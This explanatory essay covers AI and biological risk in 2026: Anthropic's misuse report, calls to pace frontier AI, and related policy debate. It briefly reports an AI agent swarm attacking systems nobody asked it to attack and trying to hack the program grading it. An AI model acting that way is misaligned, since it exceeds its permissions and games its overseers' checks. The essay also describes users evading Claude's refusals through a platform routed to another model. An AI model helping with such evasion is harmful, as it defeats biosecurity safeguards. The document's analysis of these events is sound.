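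The OpenAI Foundation has promised more money, but only part of it is for biosecurity. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a commitment of at least $1 billion over the next year, spread across medical research, jobs, resilience to AI and other programmes. In September 2026 the foundation announced more than $125 million for public health datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen, who introduced the grants, expect that better models alone will not be enough for many of the remaining breakthroughs against disease, which will also need new observations.

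OpenAI itself is funding a smaller project on early warning. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative will use its OpenAI grant to develop an international system for sharing warnings about biological threats from AI. The initiative was one of 14 organisations that OpenAI chose from more than 400 applicants.

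American public funding has been less encouraging. In August 2025 the US health department said it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although Moderna had used mRNA technology to design its COVID-19 vaccine in two days. A report from the think tank CSIS, republished by The Republic of Agora (2026), calls on the government to "reverse the decline of the biodefense enterprise" and create a White House office with some authority over the budget. CGSR (2026), the security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote after a 2026 workshop there that many experts considered the United States more vulnerable to biological threats than ever.

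## The calls to slow AI in 2026

Vaccine factories, air filters and monitoring systems take years to build, so the biological threat could be an argument for slowing AI until they are ready. In the summer and autumn of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies, and then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, called for pacing AI development, but they based very little of their case on biology.

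### The July statement

AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, and 1,171 of them have signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, progress might accelerate until nobody could understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would need.

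That is a request for the means to slow AI, not for a slowdown itself, so people who disagreed about whether to slow down could still sign it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

The statement does not mention biological weapons. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures and comments as of 28 July, contains 70 public comments from signers. Three mention biological weapons, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a group, and all three list them alongside cyber risks. Far more are about competition, loss of control and the speed of progress.

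These comments are weak evidence of what persuaded people, because the statement had already set the subject. A randomised message test would be better evidence, at least for the general public. Researchers would describe the same slowdown to several groups, give each group a different reason for it (biological weapons, hacking or loss of control), and compare the levels of support. If about half of people support the slowdown, each group needs roughly 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points. Polling people only on how much they worry about each danger wouldn't show which reason increases support for a slowdown, because someone can be very worried about biological weapons and still prefer DNA screening to slower AI.

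### Five cases without a clear purpose

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned publicly in early September. His posts about AI development accelerating dangerously went viral, according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) credits his resignation with bringing the AI safety debate to wide public attention that week.

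In the same week, on 10 September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. The five cases in its biology section intensified the argument about slowing AI. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to make a virus spread more easily and better evade immunity. They appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform's operator had set up another company's model to handle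 requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on an animal virus with pandemic potential. Anthropic's filters confined this work to its weakest models, and the company judged that the models had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the third case, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. The last two cases concerned toxins. In one, a researcher working for a national programme asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

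All of these people were working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and it writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Research like theirs is often dual-use, and a scientist may keep a progress report vague for ordinary confidentiality reasons.

Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers hide their purpose, so a user who openly says they want to kill people is probably an amateur. This is plausible, but it makes the evidence very hard to interpret, because a competent attacker would then look much like an honest virologist. Even a scientist's sincere explanation might not show whether the work is for a weapon. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

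The cases are better evidence for controls on use than for slowing development. Nobody in the five cases used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so delaying those models would not have prevented any of the cases. The filters did stop or limit some of the work. The first case also shows that one company's filter is weak when a competitor's model will answer the same question, which is a reason for common rules. Slowing development would matter more for future cases, since it would limit how much more help AI could give the next researcher who gets past the filters.

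### Biology in Amodei's September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) two days after Anthropic's misuse report. He mentions biological weapons once when he explains why AI should slow down, in a short list of serious risks where "misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism" comes between loss of control and damage to the economy. He links that phrase to the misuse report.

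He gives more space to medicine, and in his opening he presents biology mainly as a reason to build AI. He begins with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Amodei says two other things convinced him to call for a slowdown. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions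 of dollars of damage.

Press accounts did the same. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* summarised the essay as a warning about swarms of rogue agents. Berkowitz also put the threat to the internet first.

Biology had been more prominent in Amodei's earlier warnings. In 2023 he asked the Senate to require safety tests, largely because of biological weapons, and accepted that the tests might slow AI substantially. The Effective Altruism Forum post *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* reports that in his January 2026 essay he described easy access to biological weapons as the threat that worried him most. Yet in September he wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for developers to learn much about controlling later ones.

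He probably still worried about biology in September, as he had in January, but he seems to think extra time is useful mainly for alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He wants another year or two for that work. A company can already filter a model's answers about viruses, if only crudely, but nobody has an equivalent filter for a model that is working against its own developers.

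Amodei's follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), supports this reading. He writes that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and tests. He says loss of control also depends on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

Extra time could still help reduce biological risks. A year's delay might let a laboratory trial finish before the models it tested were out of date, or give NIST time to set up its checks on DNA suppliers. But these gains depend on the danger coming from the models that companies agree to slow. Kaelber doubts that it does, because much biological design relies on smaller, specialised tools. Slowing closed American models would also give open-weight developers time to catch up, unless they slowed down too.

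### Rivals, Washington and Beijing

Sam Altman replied the day the essay came out, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" in a post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). He added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops rival models, wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Neither man mentioned biology in the replies that Reece and Berkowitz quote.

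Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. She also wanted to stop sales of the most advanced chips to countries such as China. Berkowitz describes "a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" that week, but the main federal bills on frontier AI were still pending as the congressional session neared its end.

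On 29 September, President Trump met the heads of the leading technology companies, and he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what they called "super intelligence". The accord commits the companies to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An audit can show whether a company follows its own procedures for biological risk, but it doesn't limit how fast the company develops its next model.

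Five days before the accord, Trump had met China's president, Xi Jinping. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published that day, urged the two leaders to start work on AI and biological weapons, and cited the AI companies' reports as the reason for urgency. It was one of the few responses that autumn to put biology at the centre.

According to Amodei, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. The hotline resembles the exchange of warnings that Goldsmith proposed, and either government could presumably use it to report a biological threat. A hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, so it is compatible with Lewis's view in August that an agreement to limit AI itself was unrealistic.

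Amodei's position on China made some people doubt that he was the right person to call for cooperation. His plan ends with democratic governments trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones, but he also wants to keep advanced chips from China, and he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position". Shultz accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war. Restricting chips does make coordination harder, since China has less reason to trust a partner that is trying to hold it back. Amodei answers, much as he did in 2023, that a longer American lead gives American companies more time to be careful.

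### Are the warnings self-serving?

According to Berkowitz, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. Opponents of restricting open-weight models also object that it would concentrate power, and Palihapitiya applies that objection to slowing AI.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a more careful version of the charge. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, preparing to go public, and telling people that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

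Palihapitiya objects to restrictions that would favour Anthropic, while Karpf objects to letting the industry restrain itself. Karpf's objection is an argument for stronger public regulation and perhaps for a slowdown that Anthropic does not design.

Amodei's essay gives both some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leading company keeps its lead. Rules that are expensive to follow could also keep out new competitors, whether or not anyone intended that.

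People with less to gain from protecting Anthropic's lead also supported pacing, including Altman, whose company, OpenAI, was behind Anthropic. Of the 1,134 people who had signed the July statement by 28 July, 601 worked somewhere other than Anthropic. Among all signers, 267 stayed anonymous and so gained no personal publicity. This makes it hard to explain the whole movement as an Anthropic sales campaign, though it doesn't fully refute the charge, because OpenAI and Google are also large companies that could benefit from rules a newcomer can't afford to follow.

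Amodei writes that Anthropic has called for regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture regulators. In his November essay he adds that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says at other times it doesn't.

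Anthropic's use of biology fits the marketing theory poorly. A company that wanted to frighten people into buying or regulating AI could have built its campaign on engineered pandemics, especially two days after publishing five suspicious cases, but Amodei mentioned the subject in a single phrase. The misuse report is also an awkward advertisement, since customers can read in it that a banned operator returned within days. A cynic can answer that the report shows off Anthropic's detective work and makes an unnamed competitor look careless. Both effects are possible, but neither affects whether the cases happened.

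Outside checks are more useful than guesses about motive. Uplift trials can test the warnings, and evaluators inside a company can check whether it describes its safeguards accurately. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR's staff could tell the public that a biological filter was missing, but they couldn't make Anthropic add one or delay a release.

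### Two proposals on 30 November

Amodei's November essay sets out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most capable models. The speed limit, which applies to AI that improves AI, is again meant to keep people in control. Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large.

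He also wants states to remain free to pass stronger safety laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but adds that liability is not enough on its own. This is particularly true of biology, since a pandemic could cost far more than any company is worth, and the threat of paying damages would therefore do least to deter the worst outcome.

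Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the plan is much too modest. He expects that reducing the risks to a very low level will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a purely domestic slowdown could not last long enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would have the country resume development as slowly as circumstances allowed. Lifland is also worried about control, specifically how to align superintelligent AI.

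On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). To measure ability, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

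Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using perplexity as the measure would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

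Perplexity would be an especially poor guide to biological danger. Virology is a tiny fraction of all text, so a developer could remove it from the training data, or add much more of it, and barely change the overall score. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker. A protein design model that doesn't process ordinary text would have no score on this scale. OpenAI's proposal partly allows for this by requiring safeguards at each limit, but somebody would still have to test each model's biological capabilities separately.

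### What companies slowed down

The clearest case of a slowdown came before Amodei's essay. In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Berkowitz. Altman endorsed pacing the following month, but OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has taken voluntary first steps towards his five principles, including its work with embedded evaluators. As of 4 December, though, the two companies were still publicly discussing how to measure progress and had not announced a shared limit on it. Concern about biology had led Anthropic to restrict what Fable 5's users could ask, but not to delay the model.
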